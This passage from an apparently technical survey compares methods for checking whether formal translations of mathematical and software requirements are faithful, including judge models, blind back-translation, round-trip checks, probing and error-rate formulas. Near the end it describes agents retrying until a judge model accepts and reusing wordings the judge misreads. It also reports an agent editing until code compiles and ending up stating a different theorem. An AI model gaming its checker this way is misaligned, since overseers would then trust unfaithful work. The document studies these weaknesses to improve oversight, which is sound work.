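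The perfect record on the 104 pairs is less impressive than it looks. People had originally labelled those pairs as faithful, and Li and colleagues relabelled them after a review. Most were reviewed because Li and colleagues' own tools had rejected them, although a person made each final decision. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that a library fact can in principle connect any two proved statements, so acceptance is evidence of faithfulness, not proof. SemantEq, like BEq, also compares a candidate only with the reference, so a candidate that repeats a mistake in the reference passes.

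### Comparing structure

Another approach avoids proofs and compares how the statements are built. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)*, first have Lean write both statements in a standard style. They then turn each one into a tree, with operators such as "≤" or "for every" at the branching points and variables and constants at the ends. The distance d between two trees is the lowest total cost of the edits that turn one into the other, such as inserting, deleting or relabelling a point. Renaming a variable throughout a statement can count as a single harmless change. The similarity score is

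> 1 − d / (number of points in the larger tree)

and a pair counts as equivalent if its score is above a chosen threshold.

Unrelated theorems, such as 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem, usually have very different trees, so it does not matter that both have proofs. GTED is also fast and gives a verdict on every pair. Liu, Zhu and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on translations of problems from two benchmarks. On miniF2F, a set of competition problems, GTED agreed with the labels 70.7% of the time and BEq 67.8%. On ProofNet, which has undergraduate mathematics, GTED agreed 69.9% of the time and BEq 55.9%, but BLEU did as well as GTED.

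Tree comparison can rate two statements as similar when their meanings differ, because a small edit can change the meaning completely. Writing "<" for "≤", which made the sorting specification too strict, relabels only one node, so in a tree with 20 nodes the similarity is still 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. Statements A and C also have the same parts in a slightly different order. On miniF2F, about 11% of the pairs that GTED accepted were wrong, compared with under 2% of those that BEq accepted. *ASSESS* (2025) adds transformations that preserve meaning to the tree comparison, and reports better agreement with experts than earlier measures.

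### Probing the consequences

Mohammad and Sheikh propose a test that needs no reference formalization. It relies on the idea that two statements with the same meaning should imply, and be implied by, the same statements. A language model reads the requirement, writes further statements called probes, and predicts how each should relate to a correct formalization. Another model translates the probes into Lean, and software checks which ones the candidate formalization implies and which ones imply it. A mismatch with the predictions suggests that the candidate is wrong.

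One of their cases starts from the theorem that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there, which roughly means that it cannot become steeper without limit. The candidate omitted the word "closed". A probe about the function 1/x on the interval between 0 and 1, excluding the endpoints, exposed the omission. The function is continuous there but grows without limit near 0, so the candidate falsely implied that it is uniformly continuous.

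A check for faithfulness must test implication in both directions. A candidate that claims too much still implies the correct statement, so testing only for that implication would miss the error. Testing only whether the correct statement implies the candidate would miss a candidate that claims too little.

To measure how well this works, Mohammad and Sheikh built DriftBench, a collection of requirements paired with Lean statements. They give its size as 2,183 pairs, though their breakdown by subject adds up to 2,132. Fixed rules altered more than half of the statements in one or more of four ways:

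- swapping "for every" and "there is"
- dropping a condition
- changing how much the conclusion claims
- changing the type of an object, for example from real to rational numbers.

Probing detected 89.6% of the altered statements and raised a false alarm on 3.0% of the faithful ones. A judge model detected 63.3% at the same false-alarm rate. Probing detected over 90% of each of the first three kinds of alteration but only 66% of the type changes.

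These conditions favour the method, because the probe generator looks for the same four kinds of alteration that the benchmark contains. A second test used 384 real translations by a model, which two experts had labelled. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, probing scored 0.77 against the experts' labels and judge models scored 0.58. The two experts scored 0.81 against each other. This second test is stronger evidence than the benchmark that the method is useful in practice.

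Mohammad and Sheikh also prove a theorem about how many probes are enough. Suppose that each probe has a chance of at least α of exposing a given error. The chance that k independent probes all miss it is then at most (1 − α)ᵏ, which is no more than e^(−αk). To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

> k ≥ (1/α) · ln(1/δ)

They estimate α at 0.62 for swapped quantifiers and 0.31 for type changes. By the calculation in Mohammad and Sheikh's slides, catching an error with 99% probability takes about 7 to 15 probes, depending on the kind of error.

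The theorem needs three assumptions. The first is that suitable probes exist and the model finds them often enough. The second is that the prover settles every probe, but in practice it has 30 seconds for each one and misses about 7% of the provable cases. To allow for this, the paper subtracts 0.07 from the guaranteed probability for every probe, so with 15 probes it subtracts 1.05 and no guarantee remains. That bound is crude, and the true loss is small if the prover's failures are independent. The third assumption is that the predictions are correct. They come from a language model's reading of the requirement, so if the model misreads it, the probes test the candidate against the wrong meaning.

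The first assumption cannot hold for proved theorems. Given T, every theorem implies all the others and follows from any statement. A and C are both theorems, so with a perfect prover every probe would give the same result for both. Probing can separate them in practice only because the prover is limited. In 30 seconds, it may be able to derive a probe from A but not from C, which doesn't help with the proof. Mohammad and Sheikh trace 63% of their false alarms to the prover's failures and suggest using a stronger one. That would remove some false alarms but also make true statements harder to tell apart.

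They also describe an error as undetectable if it changes a mathematical convention but leaves every probe's result the same. In their example, the requirement is that every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective. A homomorphism is a map that respects the operation, such as addition, and the requirement means that if only the neutral element goes to the neutral element, no two elements go to the same place. The candidate replaced the group with a monoid, in which an operation need not be reversible. All the probes agreed with the candidate. But the new statement is false if the map starts from the monoid. The map that sends a pair of natural numbers (a, b) to a + b sends only (0, 0) to 0, yet it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. A probe about this map could have exposed the error, so it was detectable and the model had written the wrong probes.

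### Preserving truth and falsehood

A more modest demand is that translation should not change whether a claim is correct. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to reasoning steps written in ordinary language, requiring that a valid step become a true formal statement and an invalid step a false one. A translator that breaks either condition is certainly unfaithful, and a proof assistant can often demonstrate the failure by proving or disproving the output. *FaithformBench* uses this to catch translators that silently repair mistakes.

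Meeting both conditions does not make a translator faithful. Cornish and colleagues imagine one that turns every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid step into 0 = 1. It never changes a truth value, but its output contains nothing about the subject of the step, so someone who asked for a theorem about prime numbers would get a proof that 0 = 0.

This translator would also pass a test of unrestricted provable equivalence, because every statement with a proof is equivalent to 0 = 0 and every statement with a disproof is equivalent to 0 = 1. Once the statements have been proved or disproved, such a test can detect only their truth values. Faithfulness also depends on what a statement is about, which is why BEq, SemantEq and GTED all depend on how one statement is built from the other or resembles it.

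### Requirements with more than one reading

So far we have assumed that the requirement has one meaning, which the formal statement either captures or misses. Even a requirement with one meaning can have many correct formalizations. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) notes that they may differ in names, structure or level of abstraction, provided each is equivalent to the requirement by the chosen criterion. A requirement with several readings that are not equivalent is a harder case.

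Even translating the theorem about maxima requires interpretation. The English sentence omits the condition that the set is nonempty, so B is the more literal translation. Mathematicians prefer A because they know that the author meant to state a true theorem and took the condition for granted. But a translator that always adds whatever makes a claim true would also hide real mistakes. Zhang and colleagues flagged 18 of their 227 textbook statements as false as written or missing context. It is unclear whether a faithful translation of such statements should keep the error or repair it.

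Missing context can mislead experts too. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao et al., 2026) discusses a textbook exercise that does not specify whether the scalars of a vector space V are real or complex. Earlier in the book, the author says that results of this kind should hold for both. The reference formalization in ProofNet covered only complex numbers until later reviewers corrected it. Anyone who saw only the exercise could not have known which version was faithful.

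Feng and colleagues call a case undecidable when the available information cannot support a definite verdict, and they argue that an evaluator should say so instead of guessing. They removed the surrounding context from a set of examples, which made 85 of them undecidable. The best of the eight models they tested, GPT-6 Astra, recognised only 28.2% of these. For many of the rest, the models gave a definite verdict anyway.

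The definition of ε-faithfulness gives sensible results in some of these cases. Suppose half of all competent mathematicians would read a requirement one way and half another, and the two versions are not provably equivalent. No candidate can then match more than half of the acceptable formalizations, so none is ε-faithful for any ε below 0.5, and the requirement itself needs more detail.

Software requests can be ambiguous too. "Sort the employees by age" leaves open how to order two people of the same age. One specification might allow either order, while another might require them to stay in the order of the original list. Both are reasonable readings, and a program could meet the first and fail the second. Comparing the formal statements cannot determine which one is faithful, so somebody has to ask the person who made the request.

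## Methods for checking faithfulness without a reference answer

BEq and SemantEq need a reference formalization, which new software usually lacks, so checks on new software have to start from the requirement, as consequence probing does. A related method tests whether later theorems still follow from a statement, but *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) warns that a statement can pass every such test and still be unfaithful. Researchers have tried four other methods, which differ mainly in how far they rely on a language model's reading of the requirement and its formalization.

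### Asking a model directly

The simplest method is to give a judge model the requirement and the formal statement, along with the definitions the statement uses, and ask whether the two mean the same thing.

Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, used a judge to check an AI agent's Lean translation of a textbook on differential equations. For each statement, the judge had to answer two questions:

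1. If the Lean statement is true, does the textbook statement follow?
2. If the textbook statement is true, does the Lean statement follow?

If both answers are yes, the translation is faithful. If only the first is yes, the Lean statement claims more than the textbook, and Meek and colleagues still accept the translation. If the first answer is no, the translation fails. For example, one textbook theorem covers matrices of every size n, but the agent wrote seven separate theorems, for n = 1 to n = 7. The judge rejected this translation because the seven theorems do not imply the textbook claim, even though the textbook claim implies all of them. In total, the judge rejected 42% of the agent's statements.

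Two of the researchers graded 20 of the verdicts and agreed with 18. In both disagreements, the judge had rejected a faithful translation because it misinterpreted a Lean convention. One disagreement was over the definition of a power-bounded matrix, a matrix whose powers all stay below some constant in size. The Lean definition takes the constant as an input, and users add "there is a constant such that" to express the textbook notion. This is normal style in Mathlib, but the judge treated the input as an extra condition.

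Judges do worse on statements from large projects, where the meaning can depend on definitions in many files. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) contains 197 statements from 18 real Lean projects, 110 of them unfaithful, along with the definitions behind each one. The best of six models, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% of the statements correctly. A longer prompt asking for a structured analysis raised the share of unfaithful statements it caught from 80.9% to 92.7%. But the model also rejected more faithful statements, and the share of its rejections that were correct fell from 88.1% to 72.1%. These scores partly measure agreement with another model, because GPT-6 Astra proposed the labels and a person settled only the uncertain cases.

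A judge can also correctly reject a translation for the wrong reason. In one of Qiu and colleagues' cases, the source described a cryptographic protocol over a number system in which subtraction is always possible, but the Lean version also allowed systems without subtraction. GPT-6.1 Sol rejected the translation, but its explanation cited possible problems with a different definition. It also wrongly claimed that any system the Lean version allowed could be given a subtraction operation. The numbers 0 and 1, with "or" as addition, are a counterexample, because 1 + x is always 1 and so nothing can be added to 1 to give 0. Anyone who repaired the statement by following the model's explanation would have left the real fault in place. GPT-6 Astra reviewed 101 of GPT-6.1 Sol's correct rejections and rated the reasons in 92 of them as consistent with the reference explanation.

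The requirement can also bias the judge. Amster and colleagues argue that a judge in the sorting example already knows from the requirement what the specification should say, so it may mistake the ordering clause for a full description of sorting and overlook the empty list. To test this, they had one model describe formal statements in English, either with or without seeing the requirement, and a second model compare each description with the requirement. When the first model had seen the requirement, the share of unfaithful statements caught was 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points lower.

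### Describing the statement blind

Amster and colleagues' tool, claimcheck, therefore hides the requirement from the model that reads the formal statement. It has two steps:

1. One model receives the formal statement and any definitions needed to read it, and describes in plain English what the statement guarantees.
2. A second model, the judge, receives the requirement and the description. It decides whether they express the same guarantee and names any difference. It does not see the formal statement.

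In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element from an array a and return the result as c. The specification, in Dafny, is:

```
requires a.Length > 0
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

The first line requires the array to be non-empty, and the second requires c to equal a slice of a. Dafny counts positions from 0, and a slice includes its starting position but not its end position. If a is [7, 8, 9], its length is 3, so the slice covers positions 0 and 1, and c must be [7, 8]. These lines therefore require the program to remove the last element instead of the first. The correct slice would be a[1..], which gives [8, 9].

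A reader expecting "remove the front element" sees a slice one element shorter than the array and may not check which end is missing. Without that expectation, the first model wrote that c contains all the elements except the last. The judge compared "front" with "last" and rejected the specification.

Amster and colleagues tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs, each consisting of a requirement and a formal statement in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle or Rocq. They made most of the unfaithful pairs by altering one side of a correct pair, so a judge could score well by spotting edits without understanding the statements. To counter this, about a third of the pairs contain a rewrite that keeps the original meaning, for example by adding "and true" or a double negation. The Dafny verifier and Lean proved the rewrites in their own languages equivalent to the originals, and the Isabelle and Rocq rewrites rely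 on general laws of logic.

The score was the average of the share of faithful statements accepted and the share of unfaithful ones rejected. Claimcheck scored 8.2 to 9.8 points higher than a direct judge, depending on the language. Some of that gain came from better instructions, since claimcheck's judge also had a list of harmless rewrites and common mistakes. When the direct judge had the same list, claimcheck's lead fell to 4.2–6.0 points.

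Most of the gain from hiding the requirement came from accepting more of the faithful statements. On Lean, claimcheck caught 88.4% of the unfaithful statements, compared with 95.9% for the direct judge with the list. If the main problem were that seeing the requirement makes judges too agreeable, hiding it should have caught more unfaithful statements, so agreeableness is probably not the main problem.

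For oversight, the most important figure is often the accepted-error rate, the share of accepted statements that are unfaithful. The benchmark's totals imply that on Lean this rate was about 12% for claimcheck and 6% for the direct judge with the list, even though claimcheck had the higher average score.

The benefit also depends on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a weak judge on its own, gained up to 27.5 points from the two-step method. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge, scored between 91.4 and 94.8 in a single step, and its two-step score was within a point of its score with the list. These comparisons used a variant in which the judge also saw the formal statement. In the main test, that variant had scored 1.4 to 4.5 points lower than ordinary claimcheck. Ordinary claimcheck might help a strong judge a little more, but the pattern suggests that blind descriptions will matter less as judges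 improve.

According to Amster and colleagues, an earlier comparison in the 2025 paper *Mathesis* favoured the direct judge. The paper used DeepSeek-V3 throughout and tested both methods on Lean statements that models had written and people had labelled. The direct judge scored 0.85 and back-translation 0.65 on F1, which combines the share of errors a method finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

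*Mathesis* used an older model, but its test may be closer to real use because it included mistakes that models had actually made. In claimcheck's benchmark, 92% of the unfaithful Isabelle statements and 83% of the unfaithful Rocq statements are negations of correct ones, which is the easiest error to spot. Li and colleagues also cite a study that found large disagreement between a back-translation judge and manual review on miniF2F.

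The main weakness of back-translation is that the English description can lose details. For example, "the output is in increasing order" could describe a specification that uses "<" or one that uses "≤", and a judge that sees only the description cannot tell which.

Names can mislead the first model too. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in the formula Cube(A) makes "Cube" mean a cube and not, say, a room. A model that relies on the name of the faulty counting function in the sorting example will describe what the function should do rather than what it does. The model also needs the definition, and has to read it carefully.

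Meek and colleagues ran both methods on three collections of translated mathematics, using different families of models so that the judges would be less likely to make the same mistakes. The two methods gave the same verdict on 72.6% to 78.4% of the statements. Meek and colleagues take this as some reassurance that the errors they found are real. But in the collection with the highest agreement, each method approved about four fifths of the statements, and two judges approving that share at random would agree about 70% of the time. The methods often disagree about which statements are wrong, even when they reject a similar number.

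### Translating there and back

Another method replaces the judge's final comparison with a proof. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, check the translation of a rule in four steps:

1. A model translates the rule into logic.
2. In a separate call, a model translates the logic back into English, without seeing the original rule.
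3. A model translates that English into logic again.
4. An SMT solver looks for a situation in which one of the two logical versions is true and the other is false. If no such situation exists, the versions are equivalent and the rule passes.

They tried this on 150 rules from Texas traffic law and 77 from Texas wildlife law. All the translations used a fixed vocabulary for each subject, with terms for, say, a vehicle's speed at a given time. As with program specifications, equivalence is more informative here than for finished theorems, because a traffic rule is true in some situations and false in others.

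With Claude Opus 4.6 as the translator, 67 of the traffic rules and 48 of the wildlife rules passed on the first attempt. When a rule failed, a model looked for the first translation that had changed the meaning, then redid that step and any later ones. After up to three rounds of repair, 128 traffic rules and 66 wildlife rules passed.

A rule can pass this check even if its translation into logic has the wrong meaning. Suppose a rule requires drivers to stop for a school bus unless a barrier divides the road, and the first translation omits the exception. The second step correctly describes the logic as "drivers must stop for a school bus". The third step correctly translates that sentence back into logic, and the solver finds the two logical versions equivalent. Because the steps after the first don't use the original rule, every first translation would pass if the second and third steps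 were perfect, even one unrelated to the rule.

The test can still be informative while models are imperfect, because a model that mistranslates a rule once may make a different error the next time. Amrollahi and colleagues checked this by having a small language model compare each original rule with its English back-translation, and they counted a rule as having drifted if the model classified the two texts as unrelated or contradictory. After repair, drift was 1.45 to 2.52 times as common among rules that failed the solver's test as among those that passed, depending on the translator and the area of law. But about 16% of the rules that passed had also drifted. These figures are rough because word overlap between two texts can easily skew such a model's classifications.

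One of the researchers also read 25 of the rules without knowing the solver's verdicts. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were fully faithful, and so were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four rules each had one detail wrong. The sample is small, but it suggests that many failures are false alarms.

A pass is harder to interpret after a repair. More than half of Claude's diagnoses placed the error in the third step. Redoing that step changes only the second logical version, not the first, which is the one somebody would use. This removes a false alarm if the diagnosis is right, but it may make the second version match a mistake in the first if the diagnosis is wrong. The researcher and the model agreed on which step had gone wrong for 7 of the 11 rules that had failed.

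The diagnoses also depended on the wording of the prompt. GPT-5.2 identified the first step as the faulty one in 84% of its first diagnoses of traffic rules when instructed to check the steps in order and stop at the first fault, but in 9% when instructed to consider all the steps together.

### Numerical and vacuity checks

In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) add two mechanical checks to the model-based ones. They developed these checks while translating into Lean a reference library of mathematical functions published by NIST, the US standards institute.

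The numerical check tests a formula at sample points. One formula in the library concerns the gamma function, Γ, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole:

> Γ(z) · Γ(1 − z) = π / sin(πz), for every z that is not a whole number

A program can check a translated identity numerically by reading the Lean statement, choosing points from its domain and calculating both sides. For example, Euler's reflection formula states that Γ(z)Γ(1 − z) = π/sin(πz). At z = ½, both sides equal π, or about 3.14. If a translation had sin(z) in place of sin(πz), the right side would be about 6.55, and the check would fail.

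This check does not work on definitions, limits or infinite sums. It can miss an error that affects only a few isolated points, and a translation that covers fewer values of z than the source will also pass.

The vacuity check looks for vacuous statements, which are true for a trivial reason, such as contradictory hypotheses. It replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tests whether the proof still works. If it does, the hypotheses probably contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. The check also flags statements that Lean can prove with the simplest commands. The placeholder test works only on statements that already have a proof.

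Mei and Douglas added this check because of an error in their own project. The source takes the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function used in optics, that have positive real and imaginary parts, and lists them by distance from 0. The Lean version assumed a list of all these zeros ordered by real part. No such list exists, because some of the zeros have real parts as close to 0 as you like, so none of them can come first. The hypotheses were therefore contradictory and the theorem proved nothing about the zeros, but its proof compiled, and it passed both the direct judges and the blind back-translation.

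The combined method accepts a statement only if it passes both a direct judge and a blind back-translation and fails neither mechanical check. Mei and Douglas compared this with other methods on three sets of statements: their own set about special functions, graduate-level problems from *Beyond Compilation*, and ProofNet. LeanScorer, one of the other methods, has a model judge each part of a statement and combines the results. Each cell in the table gives the accepted-error rate, then the share of correct statements that the method flagged.

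| Method | Special functions | *Beyond Compilation* | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined checks | 4.8% / 45.1% | 1.9% / 38.4% | 9.2% / 14.7% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 15.7% / 17.6% | 4.4% / 11.4% | 14.8% / 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 31.0% / 12.1% | 9.2% / 3.3% | 21.4% / 0.6% |
| LeanScorer | 10.8% / 54.4% | 4.0% / 31.4% | 12.6% / 27.6% |

On the special functions, the combined checks accepted 105 statements, of which 5 were wrong, while GPT-5.5 alone accepted 178, of which 28 were wrong. The combined checks also flagged nearly half of the correct statements, which somebody then has to review. Mei and Douglas think this is acceptable because AI agents can deal with many of the false alarms. A stricter method will usually accept fewer errors, but LeanScorer flagged even more of the correct special-function statements and still had more than twice the accepted-error rate of the combined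 checks, so strictness does not explain the whole difference. All these rates also depend on how many unfaithful statements a set contains.

On ProofNet, the mechanical checks flagged only 5 statements beyond the 203 that the two model-based checks flagged, so most of the improvement over GPT-5.5 there probably came from requiring a second model-based check to agree. The mechanical checks added more on *Beyond Compilation*, with 44 flags on top of 151.

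The test sets also have weaknesses. The special functions set includes 100 past errors from the project, and the numerical or vacuity check had originally found 76 of them, which favours the combined method. On a separate group of 17 past errors, the combined checks and GPT-5.5 alone each caught 15. A GPT-5.2 judge supplied the labels for *Beyond Compilation*.

The numerical check tests whether a statement is true, not whether it is faithful. In *Beyond Compilation*, it flagged 41 statements that the dataset labelled correct. Mei and Douglas reviewed them and found a real defect in every one, but usually the fault was in the source, not in the translation. One problem concerned a function f that is smooth on and around the disk |z| ≤ 1 in the complex plane, with f(0) ≠ 0. It claimed that there is a constant C such that, for every m and every z in the disk,

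> |1 − Σ f⁽ᵏ⁾(0) zᵏ / (k! f(0))| ≤ C |z|ᵐ⁺¹, where the sum runs from k = 0 to m

If f(z) = eᶻ and m = 1, the sum is 1 + z, so the left side is |z| and the claim becomes |z| ≤ C|z|². This requires C to be at least 1/|z|, which grows without limit as z approaches 0, so no constant works. The judges were right to call the Lean version a faithful translation, but none of them mentioned in their explanations that the original claim was false.

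A flag like this is a false alarm about the translation, but it still helps a person who wants a true theorem. A true statement about the wrong thing is more dangerous for oversight, because it passes the numerical check.

### Finding the unfaithful part

A verdict on a whole statement does not show what to repair, so some newer methods try to locate the fault. FormalRx, a tool described in *MechAlign* (2026), predicts what kind of error a statement contains, where it is and how to correct it. *MechAlign* itself gives a reviewing agent a map of the definitions a statement depends on, because the fault may lie in one of them rather than in the statement.

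Feng and colleagues built the most detailed test of this ability. Four experts spent about eight person-months linking phrases in 460 mathematical texts to the matching pieces of Lean code, and labelled each of the 4,982 links as faithful or unfaithful. If a required condition had no counterpart in the code, they recorded a link with one end empty. In the exercise about vector spaces, for example, they linked the book's remark that scalars may be real or complex to the code that allowed only complex ones, and marked that link unfaithful. They marked the links for the correctly translated parts as faithful.

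GPT-6 Astra's overall verdicts were right 93.1% of the time, averaged over faithful and unfaithful items. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective items, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. When an item had exactly two, the model usually found one and missed the other. Most of the defects it missed were in places it had never linked, so its main difficulty was finding defects rather than judging them. Repeated attempts did not help much. On average, the models tested failed to find nearly two thirds of the defects in any of three attempts.

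Correctly rejecting an unfaithful statement is enough to keep it out of use, even if the judge misses some of its defects. The missed defects matter when somebody repairs the statement, because fixing the one reported fault may leave others. The repaired statement then needs another check, and the judge has already overlooked the remaining fault once.

### Errors that the methods share

The ordering clause from the sorting example, with its missing condition about the items, shows where the methods overlap.

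The round trip would probably accept the clause, because a model can easily turn it into English and back without changing its meaning. A numerical test of a correct sorting program would find no violation. The clause is not vacuous, since some outputs meet it and others do not. Only a comparison with the requirement can reveal that something is missing. A direct judge may fill in the missing part because its input includes "sort a list". A blind description would avoid this, but the judge that receives it might still accept "the output is in increasing order" as a description of sorting.

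Incomplete statements were the most common kind of error in the verdicts that Meek and colleagues checked by hand. Mei and Douglas also tested 12 statements from which they had deliberately removed some of the source's content. GPT-5.5 as a direct judge flagged all 12, the numerical check flagged 10, and blind back-translation flagged 7. The numerical check probably caught most of them because an identity often becomes false when it loses a condition. If a theorem instead loses part of its conclusion, the remaining statement is still true, so the numerical check can't detect the omission.

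All the model-based methods also depend on how a model interprets the requirement. If the requirement is ambiguous, a model often uses one interpretation and gives no indication of the other, as Feng and colleagues found when they removed the surrounding context. Using models from different companies helps only if the models make different mistakes. In the Fresnel case, Mei and Douglas used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all of them missed the contradiction.

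Brunello and colleagues conclude in their survey of translation into logic that solvers give rigorous feedback on only part of the problem, while model judges can assess the whole meaning but offer no guarantee. Combining the two reduces errors, but an error such as a missing clause in a specification can still get through if every model misses it and the statement is neither false nor vacuous.

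## How accurate faithfulness scores are

A supervisor needs to know how often a judge model is wrong before relying on its verdicts. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang and colleagues measured this by comparing judge models with people. Eight AI systems translated 227 textbook statements into Lean. The statements cover algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. A translation was accepted if it compiled and two judge models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

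Every system produced more statements that compiled than statements the judges accepted. The gap was widest for an agent built on GPT-5.2, which could search Mathlib, get a first draft from a specialised model and read Lean's error messages. Lean compiled 87.2% of the agent's statements, but the judges accepted 57.7%.

Some of that 29.5-point gap could come from errors by the judges, so three people reviewed all 67 translations in it without seeing the judges' grades. At least two of the three found 54 of the translations unfaithful and the other 13 faithful. The 54 unfaithful translations account for 23.8 of the 29.5 points.

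One of the 54 came from an exercise to prove that a nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the Lean version but does not contain the identity. Gemini gave this translation 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6.

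The other seven systems had one attempt per statement and no tools, and their gaps ranged from 1.3 to 21.2 points. A small gap does not mean that a system translates well. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest gap, but its translations compiled for only 65 of the 227 statements.

To find out where the agent's errors came from, Zhang and colleagues ran it with every combination of its three tools. Access to Lean's error messages raised the share of statements that compiled by 49.3 percentage points on average. The judges accepted 27.2 points of that gain and rejected the other 22.1. An agent that keeps editing until its code compiles can end up stating a different theorem. When the agent could see error messages, the judges accepted 82.9% of the translations it finished within two steps and 11.5% of those that took 19 or more. Harder statements also take more steps, so the extra editing may not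 be the only cause of the drop.

People also checked translations that the judges had accepted. An expert confirmed 67 of 70 from the agent, and three reviewers confirmed 44 of 46 from Harmonic's system, Aristotle. Overall, 5 of 116 were wrong, an accepted-error rate of about 4%. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 10%.

These audits also give a rough estimate of how often the judges erred on the agent's work. If about 6 of the 131 accepted translations were unfaithful, the judges accepted about 6 of 60 unfaithful translations and rejected 13 of about 138 faithful ones, an error rate of roughly 10% in each case.

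### Better translators, the same judge

Zhang and colleagues later gave the same statements to two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with one attempt each and no tools. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted each model's translations of 83.3% of the statements, compared with 20.7% for its own single attempts. It rejected 54 translations that compiled. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed those rejections and classified only 4 as translation errors. They attributed 32 to mistakes by the judge, 11 to faults in the textbook statements and 7 to both.

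Claude Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work, which weakens this review. In a trial on rejections that people had already labelled, the same procedure missed about one error in six. But some mistakes by the judge, GPT-5.2, can be shown without relying on the reviewers' opinion. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 accepted one model's translation and rejected the other's, although Lean proved the two equivalent. As in BEq, each proof had to use the statement it started from. In one of these pairs, the two texts were identical, and GPT-5.2 scored one 10 and the other 2.

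The judge does not have to get worse for most of its rejections to become false alarms. Three quantities determine the result:

- **e** is the share of compiled translations that are unfaithful.
- **m** is the share of unfaithful translations that the judge accepts.
- **f** is the share of faithful translations that the judge rejects.

Out of all the compiled translations, the judge correctly rejects a share e(1 − m) and wrongly rejects a share (1 − e)f. The share of its rejections that are real errors is therefore

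> e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

The judge also accepts a share em that is unfaithful and a share (1 − e)(1 − f) that is faithful, so the accepted-error rate is

> em / (em + (1 − e)(1 − f))

The table applies both formulas to 1,000 translations and a judge with m and f both at 10%.

| Unfaithful translations (e) | Rejections that are real errors | Accepted translations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
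| 30% | 270 of 340 (79%) | 30 of 660 (4.5%) |
| 10% | 90 of 180 (50%) | 10 of 820 (1.2%) |
| 1% | 9 of 108 (8%) | 1 of 892 (0.1%) |

The top row is close to what people found for the agent, where 81% of the rejections were real errors and about 4% of the accepted translations were wrong. The bottom row is close to the results for the newer models, where 7% of the rejections were real errors.

The last column matters more for oversight because people use the accepted statements. It improves as the translator improves, even with the same judge. The improvement may be smaller than the table suggests, since the few errors a strong translator still makes could be the hardest to notice, which would raise m. But even if the judge missed all of them, the accepted-error rate in the bottom row would be only 1.1%, so nearly all the safety in that row comes from the translator.

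It is hard to tell whether e really is that low. For the newer models, Zhang and colleagues reviewed only the rejections, so errors among the accepted translations remain uncounted. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate among accepted translations is below 0.1%, people would have to check about 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and find no errors, whereas the audits above covered 116.

A judge's false alarms also limit how high scores can go. If f is 10%, even a perfect translator gets only 90% of its compiled statements accepted. GPT-5.2 accepted 88% of GPT-6 Astra's compiled statements and 87% of Claude Opus 5.5's, so these scores may be of little use for judging which model is better or how much either could still improve.

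Rankings are more reliable when the systems' scores are further apart. In *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026), two judges compared 9,022 translations with their sources. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 30.0% and gpt-oss-120b accepted 22.7%. They disagreed on about one translation in six but ranked the translation models in the same order.

A judge's average score can be accurate even when many of its individual verdicts are wrong. *ReForm* (2025) reports that the leading judges of the time were only about 86% accurate on individual statements. But when people reviewed translations of two benchmarks, the share they found faithful was within four percentage points of the judge's figure, probably because false alarms and misses partly cancelled out. Such judges are good enough for comparing models on a benchmark, but not for deciding whether to rely on a single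 specification.

### Trying again until the judge accepts

The formulas assume one attempt per requirement. In practice, an agent can revise or replace its translation whenever the judge rejects it.

Suppose a model cannot translate a certain requirement correctly, and each of its unfaithful attempts has an independent 10% chance of passing. If it makes ten attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

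Retries can therefore raise the accepted-error rate even when the judge and the translator stay the same. For example, suppose the model always translates 90 of 100 requirements faithfully and the other 10 unfaithfully, and the judge has the same 10% error rates as before. With one attempt per requirement, the judge accepts on average 81 faithful translations and 1 unfaithful one, an accepted-error rate of 1.2%. With up to ten attempts, it accepts almost all 90 faithful translations but also 6.5 unfaithful ones on average, and the rate rises to 6.7%.

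*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern for solutions to mathematical problems. Human experts rechecked answers that an automatic verifier had accepted and found that a larger share were wrong when the model had needed more attempts. A supervisor could therefore treat many rejections before an acceptance as a warning sign, but only if the system records failed attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, so the 65% is only a rough guide. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) makes a related point about asking a verifier to check the same answer repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they had GPT-5.2 grade its rejected translations five more times. Of the 50 that their review had not classified as translation errors, 37 stayed rejected, so the judge's mistakes are often tied to particular wordings. A model may never pass the judge if it keeps making the same detectable error,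 but it can reuse any wording it finds that the judge misreads.

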